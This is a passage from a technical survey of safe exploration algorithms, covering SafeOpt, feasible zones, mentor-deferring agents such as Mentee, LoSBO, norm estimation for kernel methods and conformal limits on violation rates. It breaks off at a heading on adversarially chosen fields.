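As the agent's model improves, the agent can certify a larger region, which provides data to improve the model further. Yang and colleagues asked where this process ends. Their uncertain model assigns each state-action pair a set of possible next states, without probabilities, and this set must include the true next state. A feasible zone is a set of state-action pairs in which every state satisfies the safety constraint and every possible next state can be paired with an action to form another pair in the zone. An agent that stays in the zone therefore never reaches a dead end.

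Yang and colleagues' algorithm alternates between finding the largest feasible zone under the current model and exploring that zone completely. It uses the resulting data to rule out possible next states elsewhere, removing any that would require the dynamics to change faster than their Lipschitz constant allows. They prove that the zone never shrinks, that the model never becomes less certain, and that with finitely many states and actions the process reaches an equilibrium in which neither can improve further.

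They also prove that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. The largest zone under a given model can grow only if the agent rules out possible next states outside the zone, but all its data come from inside. Without continuity, the agent cannot use those data to infer anything about the outside.

Removing every next state that conflicts with the Lipschitz constant is as hard as a classic problem for which nobody knows an efficient algorithm, so the practical version removes only those that are easy to detect. It broke no constraints in tests on simple simulated systems. One was a double integrator, an object whose velocity the agent can change in small steps, with whole-number positions and velocities. Its true Lipschitz constant is 1.73. The researchers varied the constant that the algorithm assumed:

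| Assumed constant | Iterations | Share of the largest possible zone |
|--|--|--|
| 1.73 | 8 | 100% |
| 1.90 | 10 | 100% |
| 2.00 | 2 | 1.08% |
| 2.50 | 1 | 0.84% |

An overestimate of 10% only slowed exploration, but one of 16% stopped it almost immediately. The size of the region the agent knew at the start had a similar effect. The final zone covered 0.44% of the maximum with a radius of 1 and 100% with a radius of 2. All these settings were safe.

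Yang and colleagues suggest starting with a high estimate of the constant and lowering it until exploration succeeds, without going below the true value. But an engineer who doesn't know the true value can't tell when to stop, and a constant that is too low removes the guarantee. On a simulated pendulum, exploration stopped short of the largest possible zone even with the default settings. The researchers could not tell whether the agent had reached the real limit of safe exploration or whether their approximation had left next states in the model that could have been removed.

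## Environments with traps and no certified safe start

The algorithms described so far start from a point, state or policy known to be safe, and they assume a limit on how abruptly danger can appear nearby. Without a safe start or such a limit, an agent knows nothing about an action until it tries it. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates this with a problem it calls Heaven or Hell. One action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell them apart beforehand. No algorithm can guarantee a good outcome, because any rule that picks the right action would pick the wrong one if the two were swapped.

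### When every mistake can be undone

Most exploration theory avoids this problem by assuming that the environment is ergodic, meaning that some policy leads from any state to any other with probability 1. Under this assumption, a rover that slides into a crater loses time but can always get out. SafeMDP checks for a way back before entering a state instead of assuming that every state has one.

This assumption lets the agent learn by trial and error. It can try every action often enough to learn its effects, and over a long enough run the reward lost to bad actions becomes negligible. If there are traps, the same algorithms fall into them.

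Plaut and colleagues point out that comparing the agent only with the best it could still do from its current position also assumes the problem away, though less obviously. By this measure, an agent that has chosen Hell performs perfectly from then on, because all actions there are equally bad.

### Why guaranteed optimality is fatal

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that even an agent held only to this lenient standard comes to grief. In their setting, the agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. The value of a policy is a weighted average of its future rewards, in which later rewards count for less. The theorem has three premises:

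1. The agent may face any computable environment, meaning one in which a program can calculate the probabilities of the next observation and reward from everything that has happened so far. The environment can change over time and contain traps, and it never resets.
2. The agent is asymptotically optimal in all of these environments. With probability 1, the gap between the value of its policy and the best value still attainable from its current position goes to zero.
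3. The true environment contains no heaven, which means that the value never approaches 1, whatever the agent does.

Any given event will therefore, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up destroyed or incapacitated.

Cohen and colleagues deliberately leave "destroyed" undefined. It could mean that all future rewards are zero, or that the agent's actions no longer affect what it observes. The theorem covers any such definition because it holds for every event.

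"Incapacitated" means that destruction has become inaccessible. Destruction is accessible if the agent keeps encountering some recognizable situation in which a fixed plan would destroy it with at least some fixed probability ε. The researchers argue that an agent that never again gets such opportunities must have lost most of its abilities, since even a person with only a pen could seriously injure themselves. They concede that "incapacitated" doesn't fit a chess program, which could never destroy itself.

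To see how the proof works, suppose the agent opens one of two doors every day. The left door always gives a reward of 0.5. The right door has a 10% chance of destroying the agent and otherwise gives a reward of 0.1. The agent doesn't know any of this.

Suppose the agent has survived 20 openings of the right door and never opens it again. Some computable environment is consistent with everything the agent has seen, but its 21st opening would bring a reward of 1 every day from then on. In that environment, the agent would get 0.5 forever when it could have had a value of 1, so it would not be asymptotically optimal. The same argument applies after 21 openings or a million. To satisfy the second premise, the agent must keep returning to the right door for as long as it exists. Its probability of surviving is 12% for 20 openings and 0.003% for 100.

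Opening the door less and less often may not be enough to keep the agent alive. If the agent opens it with probability 1/t on day t, its chance of survival is 47% after a thousand days and 23% after a million, and keeps falling towards zero. With probability 1/t², the agent would have an 84% chance of surviving forever, but it would open the door only a few times in total and miss any heaven that begins after the last opening.

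The general proof replaces the door with any computable plan the agent could carry out in a recurring situation. An asymptotically optimal agent must try every such plan infinitely often. If destruction remains accessible, one of these plans destroys the agent with probability at least ε each time. The chance of surviving n attempts is then at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which goes to zero as n grows. A similar result holds for agents whose gap only goes to zero on average.

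The third premise is needed because an agent that already earns almost the maximum has nothing to gain from another attempt. The premise excludes environments where near-maximal rewards can last forever, but not those where the agent occasionally receives the maximum. If the designers gave the agent near-maximal rewards permanently and it could recognize this, it could stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues consider this equivalent to freezing its policy. They also report that the three best-known asymptotically optimal agents try everything even without this premise. One uses posterior sampling, and the other two, BayesExp and Inq, seek out information.

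The theorem gives no time limit, so the destruction it predicts might not happen within any realistic lifetime. It also doesn't apply to SafeOpt, which is guaranteed to find only the best safely reachable point and whose smoothness assumptions rule out most computable environments.

The theorem also does not apply to an agent that gives up the guarantee of optimality. Cohen and colleagues describe a Bayesian agent that can take a guaranteed reward of 0.5 or try an action that yields 0 until some unknown day and 1 from then on. The agent initially assigns a 50% probability to that day never coming. Trying the action at the start is worth about 0.59, so the agent should explore. After a failure on day 100, the probability that the action will never yield a reward has risen to 99%. Another attempt is then worth less than 0.46, so the agent stops. However, this calculation does not make the early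 attempts safe.

### Mentee: leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose Mentee, an agent that explores only by letting a mentor choose its actions. The mentor could be a human or an existing program known to be safe. Mentee starts with a prior over environments and another over the mentor's possible policies. Whenever it acts for itself, it maximizes expected reward under its current beliefs.

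It decides when to defer by estimating how much it would learn. Let I_{m,k} be the information that the agent, k steps ago, expected to gain from following the mentor for m steps. The probability of deferring at the current step is

Σ_m Σ_{k<m} min(1, η I_{m,k}/m) / (m²(m + 1)),

where η is a constant that sets how readily the agent asks. The weights 1/(m²(m + 1)) add up to 1, so the result is a valid probability. Including estimates from earlier steps keeps the probability high for long enough that the agent has a real chance of following the mentor for all m steps. Some facts about an environment only emerge after a long sequence of actions.

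Because both priors have finite entropy, the agent can gain only a finite amount of information, so its probability of deferring to the mentor goes to zero. By then, the agent can accurately predict the results of both the mentor's policy and its own, so it would notice if its own were worse. In the limit, its value is at least as high as the mentor's.

Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on a 10-by-10 grid with walls, reward dispensers and traps. Each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap, which gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than the mentor and more than BayesExp, Inq and the posterior-sampling agent, all of which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor in about 7% of steps.

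Mentee's advantage over the other three agents is unsurprising, since only Mentee had help from a mentor who knew where every trap was. More interestingly, Mentee outperformed the mentor, who moved almost at random, which it could not have done by imitation alone. But the test was easy in one important respect, because the mentor's real policy was among those Mentee considered possible.

Cohen and colleagues also stress that Mentee is safe only in how it explores. Suppose the mentor always opens the left door, and Mentee believes the right door gives a reward of 1 forever with probability 2/3 and destroys Mentee with probability 1/3. Opening the right door then has an expected value of 0.67, compared with 0.5 for the left, so Mentee will open it without asking the mentor.

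### Planning for the worst plausible model

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent that avoids this mistake. At each step, it does the following:

1. It ranks its models of the environment by posterior probability and keeps the most probable ones until together they cover more than a chosen share α of the total, such as 95%.
2. It calculates the value of each policy under the least favourable of these models and selects the policy for which this worst-case value is highest.
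3. It draws one environment and one mentor policy from the posterior and calculates how well that mentor would do in that environment. If this exceeds the worst-case value from step 2 by more than a random positive amount, the agent asks the mentor to act. It also asks if the worst-case value is zero.

With α = 95%, the agent at the two doors keeps both models. The right door has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent opens the left one. With α = 60%, it would discard the model in which the right door is deadly, and would then open that door.

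For step 3, suppose the worst-case value is 0.4, the drawn mentor would achieve 0.7, and the random amount is uniform between 0 and 2. The agent then asks with probability 15%. As with Mentee, the probability of asking goes to zero and the agent's value at least approaches the mentor's.

The safety guarantee concerns events that have not yet happened, such as opening a particular door. For any such event E, Cohen and Hutter imagine a model that matches the true environment until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. No observation made before E can be evidence against this model. If α is high enough to include it, causing E has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses something else or asks the mentor. This imagined hell keeps the pessimistic agent from opening the right door for the first time, whereas the asymptotically optimal agent must keep trying that door in case it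 leads to heaven.

The probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time on its own is at most (1 − α)/w_E, where w_E is the prior probability of the model in which E leads to disaster. The designers don't have to describe E or even think of it, as long as the agent's model class contains this model.

This guarantee requires extreme caution. If w_E is one in a million, keeping the risk below 1% requires α = 99.999999%. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a while first, so that the true environment gains posterior probability. The disaster model would gain in proportion, but its probability relative to the true environment would never rise above its starting value. If the disaster model began a thousand times less probable than the true environment, α would still have to exceed 99.999% for the same guarantee.

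### What the guarantees demand of the mentor and the model

Both agents depend on a mentor who avoids disaster. The pessimistic agent's guarantee explicitly allows the mentor to cause E, and once the mentor has done so, the agent may too. If the mentor opens the right door once and survives, the guarantee no longer covers that door. An incompetent but careful mentor is less of a problem, because both agents can do better than their mentor.

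Cohen and colleagues prefer an agent that defers to a human over one that relies on a supervisor to intervene when something looks dangerous, because a human might never stumble into a complicated and disastrous sequence of actions while in control, yet fail to recognize one when the agent begins it.

Neither proof limits the number of queries over any finite time. A query probability of 1/ln t at step t goes to zero, but it would still mean almost 80,000 queries in the first million steps. The proofs don't limit early losses either, because they compare the agent with the mentor only from the agent's current situation onward. An agent that has already ruined its prospects can therefore satisfy the performance guarantee.

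The true environment must also be in the model class. This is plausible if the class contains all computable environments, but calculating a posterior over that class is infeasible in practice. A small class makes the calculation feasible, but it is then doubtful that the class contains the true environment. Cohen and Hutter present their agent as an ideal for practical algorithms to approximate and leave empirical comparisons with human mentors to others.

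### Asking only in unfamiliar situations

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, replaced the Bayesian posterior with a measure of distance. They assume that advice remains nearly valid in similar situations, a property they call local generalization. Suppose the agent is in situation x and takes the action that the mentor recommended in x′. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe then differs from the chance with the mentor's action for x by at most a constant L times the distance between x and x′.

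They first showed that this is not enough. For example, the interval from 0 to 1 could be divided into 10,000 equal sections, each with one perfectly safe action and one slightly risky one, where advice about one section doesn't help with the others. With L = 1, the risky action never carries a risk above 1 in 20,000. But an agent that faces a million random situations and has advice for only 100 sections will guess wrong about half the time, and has about a 4 in a million chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout. The theorem generalizes this to show that if the rate of queries goes to zero, then in the worst case catastrophe becomes almost certain as the number of steps grows, even though the mentor is perfectly safe.

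The agent can succeed if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn from examples. In the improved 2025 version by Plaut and colleagues, a standard learning algorithm predicts what the mentor would do. The agent follows the prediction if the mentor has recommended the same action in a similar situation, and otherwise asks the mentor. The algorithm makes a limited number of mistakes, and each does limited harm because of the similarity test.

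The agent uses the planned length of the run, T steps, to decide how much similarity is enough. If two numbers describe a situation, the number of mistakes over the run grows roughly as T^(1/6), while the largest possible harm from each mistake shrinks as T^(−1/3). The total additional risk compared with the mentor therefore falls as T^(−1/6).

Plaut and colleagues then proved that an agent with this protection also gets nearly as much reward as the mentor in environments with traps. They start both from the same state and let each follow its own path, so if the agent chooses Hell, everything it loses there counts against it. To their knowledge, this is the first guarantee of its kind for infinitely many states. They credit earlier results for finite state spaces, where an agent could eventually ask about every state, to Kosoy (2019) and to Maillard and colleagues (2019).

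The bound on queries is still high. It grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is how many numbers describe each situation. Ignoring constants, the bound for a million steps is 100,000 queries when n = 2 and more than 500,000 when n = 10.

This solution replaces the missing safe seed with the mentor and the missing smoothness assumption with local generalization. The agent doesn't need to know L, but it must be able to measure how far its current situation is from those it has asked the mentor about. Plaut and colleagues admit that detecting unfamiliar situations is difficult.

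## How the safety guarantee fails when its assumptions are wrong

An agent given a safe seed and a smoothness assumption can explore without a mentor, but its safety guarantee depends on numbers the user supplied before the first sample. Fiedler and colleagues measured how often SafeOpt takes unsafe samples when some of these numbers are wrong or when the user replaces the valid β_t with a rule of thumb.

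### Setting β to 2

They first tested the band without any exploration. They generated 100 random functions on the interval from −2 to 2, each with a norm of exactly 10 under a squared exponential kernel with a length scale of 0.14. For each function they produced 10,000 data sets of 100 readings at random points, with normal noise of standard deviation 0.1. They fitted a Gaussian process with the correct kernel and length scale to each data set, set β = 2, and checked on a fine grid whether the function stayed inside the band everywhere.

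On average, the function left the band in 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets. The standard deviation over the 100 functions was 3,882, close to the maximum of about 4,450 possible with this average. So the band must have almost never failed for many of the functions and almost always failed for others. The average of 27% is therefore a poor guide to the risk for any single drone.

The design makes the result look worse than it would in a real search. According to the published description, all readings came from points between 0 and 1, but the check covered the whole interval, so some of the failures may lie in regions where a safe explorer would not yet have gone. A function can also leave the band through its upper edge, which does no harm.

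Fiedler and colleagues therefore ran SafeOpt itself. They generated a function in the same way and set the threshold h a fifth of a standard deviation below the function's average value, so that part of the interval was unsafe. They set L 10% above the function's steepest slope and ran the algorithm 10,000 times from random safe starting points. With β = 2, 2,862 runs took at least one unsafe sample. With the valid β_t, calculated from the true norm of 10 and δ = 0.01, no run did. With the same formula but a norm bound of 2.5, a quarter of the true norm, 1,338 runs (13%) took at least one unsafe sample. The guarantee for a correct bound allows at most 1%.

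This function was the worst of 100 on which they tested the algorithm. The results for all of them were:

| Setting | Runs that never started | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final score |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| β = 2 | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| Norm bound 2.5 | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| Norm bound 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Norm bound 20 | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |

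The final score measures how good the recommended point is, on a scale from 0% at the safety threshold to 100% at the function's maximum.

SafeOpt's guarantee is meant to hold for each function separately. With a norm bound of 2.5, the average rate of unsafe runs was below 1%, but the rate for the worst function was 13 times the allowed limit. Somebody who tested the algorithm on many functions and looked only at the average would therefore miss the violation.

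Other researchers have used constants of 3 or 4 instead of 2, and many applications have gone well. Finding a good constant by trial and error would itself involve taking unsafe samples. Fiedler and colleagues conclude that SafeOpt, as people use it, explores cautiously but does not enforce a hard safety limit.

### Why engineers cannot supply a norm bound

Using the valid β_t from the table is rarely a practical solution, because it requires a correct norm bound. In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, a paper for control engineers, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) say they know of no way to derive such a bound from the knowledge that engineers normally have.

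An engineer may know the range of a quantity and roughly how fast it can change, but the norm also depends on small, rapid variations that hardly affect either. With the squared exponential kernel and length scale 1, a field that equals 1 at the points 0, 0.5 and 1 can have a norm as low as 1.25. If its values there are 1.1, 0.9 and 1.1, its norm is at least 2.15. A 10% ripple thus pushes the norm above the bound B = 2, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 would hide that ripple in single readings.

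Mathematicians have several exact expressions for the norm. One takes the smoothest function through a finite number of the field's values, computes its norm, and searches for the set of points that makes that norm largest. It requires exact values, and any finite set gives only a lower bound. Another splits the field into frequencies and adds up their energies, penalizing high frequencies heavily. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed these expressions in 2024 and found them useful for intuition and proofs, but knew of no practical case in which anyone had used them to get a number for the norm from realistic knowledge of the field.

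SafeOpt needs a numerical bound on the norm to calculate β_t. Most other kernel methods don't, because proofs of their learning rates usually require only that the norm is finite.

Choosing a very large B as a precaution stops exploration. Suppose again that the agent has a single reading of 1 at x = 0, with noise of standard deviation 0.1, and that values below 0 are harmful. With B = 2, the lower edge of the band at x = 0 is 0.42, and the agent can certify points more than 0.1 away. With B = 10, the lower edge is −0.37, so the reading doesn't confirm that even x = 0 is safe. Further readings there would raise the edge above 0, but they would never certify a point 0.1 away, even if they all equalled 1, so on a grid with that spacing the agent would never leave its starting point.

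In the experiments, this happened in 30% of runs with the correct norm and in 68% with twice the correct norm. A user who has no idea of the norm can't tell whether a cautious guess is two or ten times the correct value.

### A wrong length scale or kernel

A norm bound is specific to a kernel, so a bound that is correct for one length scale can be false for another. The jagged function from the first section can satisfy B = 2 with a length scale of 0.25, but with a length scale of 1 its norm is at least six times that bound. A model with the longer length scale also overestimates how informative each reading is about distant points, so σ_t is too small there, and a β_t based on B = 2 is far too low to compensate.

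Under a squared exponential kernel, a function with a finite norm at a short length scale may have an infinite norm at a longer one. Matérn kernels are less sensitive to the length scale. With ν = 3/2 and one parameter to tune, quadrupling the length scale multiplies a function's norm by at most eight.

Fiedler and colleagues tested SafeOpt with Matérn kernels, giving it a length scale four times too long but leaving everything else correct, including the norm under the true kernel. They report unsafe samples in 12.57% of all runs, but also report that the worst function had 943 unsafe runs out of 10,000 (9.43%). These figures contradict each other, because an average can't be higher than the worst case. Both are around ten times the rate that the guarantee would allow.

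A length scale five times too short mainly slowed the search down. Another experiment kept the correct length scale but used a squared exponential kernel to model functions generated with a rougher Matérn kernel. The theorem doesn't cover this mismatch, but the algorithm performed about as well as with the correct kernel. The researchers suspect that the length scale matters more than the type of kernel.

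Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause proposed in 2019 to gradually shorten the length scale and raise the norm bound during an ordinary search, so that the model eventually includes the true function. This doesn't help a safe explorer, because the explorer relies on the smoothest and least reliable models at the beginning, when it has the least data.

### Certifying points from a slope and a noise limit

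LoSBO (Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization), the solution proposed by Fiedler and colleagues, keeps SafeOpt's search but stops using the posterior to certify points. After a reading y_t at x_t, it adds every point x to the safe set that satisfies

y_t − E − L · d(x_t, x) ≥ h,

where E is an upper limit on the size of the noise in any reading.

The reading is off by at most E, so the true value f(x_t) is at least y_t − E. The field changes by at most L per unit of distance, so f(x) is at least f(x_t) − L · d(x_t, x), and therefore at least h. The seed is safe by assumption, so every point the agent samples is safe.

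This guarantee holds with certainty, not just with high probability. It doesn't depend on the kernel, the length scale, the norm or β_t, which now affect only how efficiently the agent searches, so the user can adjust them during a run without risk. The proof still works if the noise limit varies from point to point, or if some other known function of distance limits how fast the field can fall.

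In the running example, the field has L = 2, and one could set E = 0.3, which is three standard deviations of the noise. The reading of 1 at x = 0 then certifies all points out to 0.35, while SafeOpt's Lipschitz test with a valid β_t reaches only 0.21. But normal noise has no upper limit, and about one reading in 740 will be too high by more than 0.3, so the certificate based on it may be wrong.

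LoSBO also can't average out noise, because each certificate depends on a single reading. Suppose the true value at x = 0 is only 0.2 above the threshold. A typical reading is then 0.2 above it, and subtracting the noise limit of 0.3 gives a negative number, so the reading certifies nothing. The agent has to wait for a reading that is at least 0.1 too high, and even then it can certify only points very close to x = 0. SafeOpt could take a hundred readings, narrow the band to ±0.06, and certify points up to about 0.07 away.

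For the same reason, LoSBO has no guarantee of finding the best reachable point. SafeOpt's proof relies on a narrower band certifying more points, but in LoSBO the band can become very narrow without certifying anything. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO explores badly on some fields, but they did not encounter such a field.

On the 100 test functions, LoSBO took no unsafe samples, failed to start in only 0.018% of runs and reached a final score of 90.9%. It did better than SafeOpt with the correct norm, probably because it searched with β = 2. This value gives a narrow, overconfident band, which makes the search more aggressive but doesn't affect safety in LoSBO. Another version, which doesn't need a grid, treats the safe set as a collection of balls around the sampled points and searches each ball separately. It was tested on functions with up to ten parameters.

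Fiedler and colleagues calculated L from the function itself in all these tests. They report no test with a wrong L, although a value that is too low would break LoSBO's guarantee, just as a norm bound that is too low breaks SafeOpt's. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, object that L and the noise limit are also usually unknown, and that estimating L is about as hard as estimating the norm. Fiedler and colleagues agree that nobody should estimate L from samples, since those samples would already have to be safe. They argue for L because it has a physical meaning, so an engineer may be able to derive a maximum slope from physics or a detailed simulation, and can at least judge whether a proposed value is plausible.

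### Estimating the norm during exploration

Tokmak and colleagues keep the norm bound but calculate it from the data. A lower limit is easy to find, because the smoothest function through the field's exact values never has a larger norm than the field. An upper limit is much harder, because the field could have a narrow spike between any finite set of readings. Any such estimate therefore needs an assumption about which fields are likely.

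*PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) introduced the first version, an algorithm of the same name that estimates a bound on the true field's norm from random functions that fit the readings. It averages the norms of these functions and adds a margin because their number is finite. The result is a valid bound if the average norm of such functions is at least as large as the norm of the true field, but assuming this is nearly the same as assuming a norm bound.

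The 2025 algorithm replaces this assumption. At each step it does the following:

1. It places a kernel bump at each point sampled so far and several hundred more at random points.
2. It draws random weights between −1 and 1 for the additional bumps. It then sets the weights at the sampled points so that the sum passes through the readings, allowing for noise.
3. It calculates the norm of the resulting function, and repeats the procedure until it has 1,000 functions.
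4. It discards some of the largest norms and uses the largest remaining one as B.

If the norm of the true field comes from the same distribution as the 1,000 simulated norms, it is equally likely to fall anywhere in their ranking, so it is probably not among the highest. The algorithm can therefore discard the highest 78 or so norms and still keep the risk of an underestimate below 10%, with 99% confidence that the simulated functions are representative. A neural network trained on simulated searches provides a second estimate, which the algorithm uses only to make the bound more cautious.

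If the assumption is true, all samples are safe with probability at least 0.9 · 0.99, or about 89%, with 99% confidence. This is much weaker than SafeOpt's 99%, mainly because Tokmak and colleagues accepted a 10% risk for the norm.

The algorithm underestimated the norm on two of 200 test fields with norms between 1 and 10. The test favoured the method, because the fields were generated from random kernel bumps, which the algorithm also uses. The paper admits that nobody can sample from the process by which nature produces reward functions. In effect, the algorithm puts a prior on the field, so its guarantee holds on average over many fields, which suits a fleet of drones. The user no longer has to guess the norm bound B but must choose the number of bumps and the maximum size of their weights, and larger weights lead to larger norms. The readings can only partly correct a bad choice.

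The algorithm also calculates separate norms for small cubes around the sampled points, which is useful even when the norm is known. Fields are often roughest where they are unsafe. For example, if a system's deviation from its target is multiplied by a number a at every step, the deviation slowly disappears when a = 0.9999 but grows without limit when a = 1.0001, so a tiny change in a changes the reward enormously. A single norm for the whole range has to cover this jump, which makes the band very wide everywhere. An agent that stays on the stable side can use a much smaller local norm.

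Tokmak and colleagues tested the algorithm on six simulated control tasks with up to eight parameters, and it improved the reward in all of them without an unsafe sample. SafeOpt with a low guess for the norm often broke the safety limit, for example by crashing a simulated lunar lander, and with a high guess it mostly explored very little or stopped early. They also tuned two parameters of a controller for a real Furuta pendulum, a rod balanced on a rotating arm, and all 30 experiments were safe.

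### Simulating the noise or the whole field

The ranking argument in this algorithm comes from the scenario approach, a technique used in control engineering. The technique simulates an unknown random quantity many times and chooses a limit that covers all or nearly all of the simulated values, so that the actual quantity will probably stay within it.

The usual confidence bands assume that large errors are no more likely than under a normal distribution, and that the noise is equally strong everywhere. Radar measurements and network delays, for instance, can violate these assumptions. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* presents an algorithm that only requires that the user can simulate the noise. At each step, the algorithm simulates enough errors (71 at the first step with the paper's settings) and takes the largest as the noise limit. With high confidence,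 the chance that the real error exceeds this limit is at most 10%. That 10% applies to each reading separately.

This bound gives a much wider band than the usual ones because it allows for all the errors pointing in the same direction, while the usual bounds use the fact that independent errors tend to cancel out. With a noise limit of 0.3, the band at a point never becomes narrower than ±0.3, however many readings the agent takes there. The proof that the algorithm finds the best reachable point also requires that β_t not grow too fast. The paper checks this condition in one experiment but does not prove it in general.

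In the paper's test on a field with heavy-tailed noise, the method stayed safe and an algorithm with the usual band did not. The usual band had a noise scale of 0.00001, thousands of times smaller than the actual noise over most of the range, so this comparison mainly shows what happens when the noise scale is badly wrong. In a simulation of a robot arm, the method tuned two parameters over 200 trials, none of which was unsafe. The user still has to supply the norm, which is the harder number to find.

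*Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues, 2026) simulates the whole field and needs neither B nor L. The user chooses a set of basis functions and a distribution for their weights. For each simulated field, the algorithm draws random weights and random noise, then changes the weights as little as possible so that the field matches the readings minus the simulated noise. At every point, the band runs from the lowest simulated value to the highest, and the point counts as safe if the band's lower edge is at or above h.

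This method can also handle fields with sudden jumps, which a Lipschitz constant rules out, provided that the basis functions include such jumps. The basic version needs 21,338 simulations in an example with 1,000 candidate points. A refined theorem reduces this number by using the fact that most of the simulated fields never touch the edge of the band. In the same example, only 28 fields determined the band, and 674 simulations were enough.

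The safety guarantee applies to each step separately, and in the experiments it allowed a failure probability of up to 10% per step. If each step failed independently with a probability of 10%, the chance of at least one failure in 20 steps would be 88%. In all 20 experiments on a real Furuta pendulum, both angles stayed within their limits, so the method did better there than its theorem guarantees.

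The guarantee also assumes that the true field is drawn from the same distribution as the simulated ones, and that this remains true after every reading. The adjusted simulations generally do not follow the Bayesian posterior, so having the right prior does not ensure that this assumption holds. Tokmak and colleagues leave the effects of a wrong distribution to future work.

### Extrapolating the norm from exact values

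*Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026) estimates the norm of a fixed function instead of treating the field as random. It interpolates the function's exact values on denser and denser sets of points and records the norm of each interpolant. These norms approach the true norm from below.

For Matérn and similar kernels, recent theory shows how fast the gap closes. If the function is somewhat smoother than its kernel requires, the gap shrinks as a power of h_X, the largest distance from any location to the nearest sampled point. The method fits the curve

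squared norm = c − c′ · h_X^b

to the recorded values and uses √c as its estimate. If the squared norm is 3, then 3.5 and then 3.75 as h_X halves each time, the increases also halve, which suggests a limit of 4 and a norm of 2. A second algorithm fits the size of the increases and adds up all those still to come, to estimate an upper bound. If the function has no finite norm at all, the recorded norms keep growing, which the user can notice.

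The method requires noiseless values from everywhere in the range, with no risk in obtaining them. For example, an engineer who wants to replace a slow control program with a fast approximation can get such values by running the original offline as often as necessary. A safe explorer has only noisy readings from a small region. It could apply the method to a simulator, but the result would be the simulator's norm rather than the real system's. The theory also doesn't cover the squared exponential kernel. Because the curve comes from a finite number of points, an estimated upper bound can still be too low if the extrapolation starts before the norms have settled into their final pattern.

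### Limiting the rate of violations

All these methods try to avoid every unsafe sample and need some knowledge of the field to do so. Zhang, Park and Simeone's 2023 algorithm, SAFE-BOCP, instead allows a chosen proportion of samples to be unsafe, which lets it assume nothing about the field's smoothness. It uses online conformal prediction, which widens an interval after errors and narrows it after successes, so that the error rate stays close to a target.

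In a simplified version, the agent keeps a number θ that starts at 0 and determines β, with a higher θ giving a wider band. After each sample, θ rises by η(1 − α) if the sample was unsafe and falls by ηα if it was safe, where α is the target rate of unsafe samples and η sets how strongly the agent reacts. Once θ reaches 1, β becomes infinite and the agent may sample only the safe seed until θ falls below 1.

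After T samples, V of them unsafe, θ equals η(V − αT). An unsafe sample can occur only while θ is below 1, so θ never reaches 1 + η. It follows that

V < αT + 1 + 1/η.

With α = 4%, η = 1 and 100 samples, at most 5 samples are unsafe. This bound does not depend on the kernel, the norm or the Lipschitz constant. If they are wrong, the agent makes more mistakes at first, and the rule then widens the band or sends the agent back to the seed.

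The agent has to find out after each sample whether it was safe. If the readings are noisy, it can't be sure, and the guarantee then holds only with high probability. The rule also doesn't limit how bad an unsafe sample may be. Several unsafe samples may occur in quick succession after a long safe period, because θ is then low and the band is narrow. The band keeps narrowing as long as nothing goes wrong, so the agent tends to use up the violations it is allowed. This would be acceptable for film recommendations, where a poor suggestion does little damage, but not for a drone that a single crash would destroy.

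### What each method needs and guarantees

All the methods that choose samples also need a safe seed.

| Method | What the user must know in advance | What it guarantees |
|--|--|--|
| SafeOpt with β = 2 | Kernel, L | Nothing |
| SafeOpt with a valid β_t | Kernel, norm bound B, L, noise scale | All samples safe with probability 1 − δ; finds the best reachable point |
| LoSBO | L, strict noise limit E | All samples safe with certainty; may not find the best reachable point |
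| PACSBO | Kernel, noise scale, random functions whose average norm is at least the true norm | A valid norm bound with high probability |
| Norm from ranked random functions (Tokmak and colleagues, 2025) | Kernel, noise scale, random functions whose norms follow the same distribution as the true norm | All samples safe with a probability of about 89% at the published settings |
| Simulated noise | Kernel, norm, distribution of the noise | Protection against unusual noise, with a 10% risk per reading at the published settings |
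| Simulated fields (Tokmak and colleagues, 2026) | Distribution of the field and of the noise | Each sample safe with a probability of 90% at the published settings |
| Extrapolated norm (Wenzel and colleagues) | Matérn-type kernel, extra smoothness, exact values from the whole range | An estimate of the norm or of an upper bound, but no safety guarantee of its own |
| Online conformal prediction | Whether each sample was safe, once it has been taken | A limit on the share of unsafe samples, for any field |

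## Fields whose shape an adversary chooses

A wrong norm bound is usually an honest mistake, but sometimes a person wants the agent to fail. Suppose an opponent designs the field and knows the algorithm, the kernel and the safe seed. The opponent cannot falsify the readings, so each is still the true value plus ordinary noise.

SafeOpt's guarantee covers every field with norm at most B, so an adversary who must stay within that bound can slow the agent down, but every sample remains safe with probability at least 1 − δ. If the adversary can exceed the bound, the guarantee no longer holds, yet the posterior variance keeps shrinking as it would if the bound held. In both cases, the harm depends on how narrow a dangerous spot can be.

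### How narrow a pit can be

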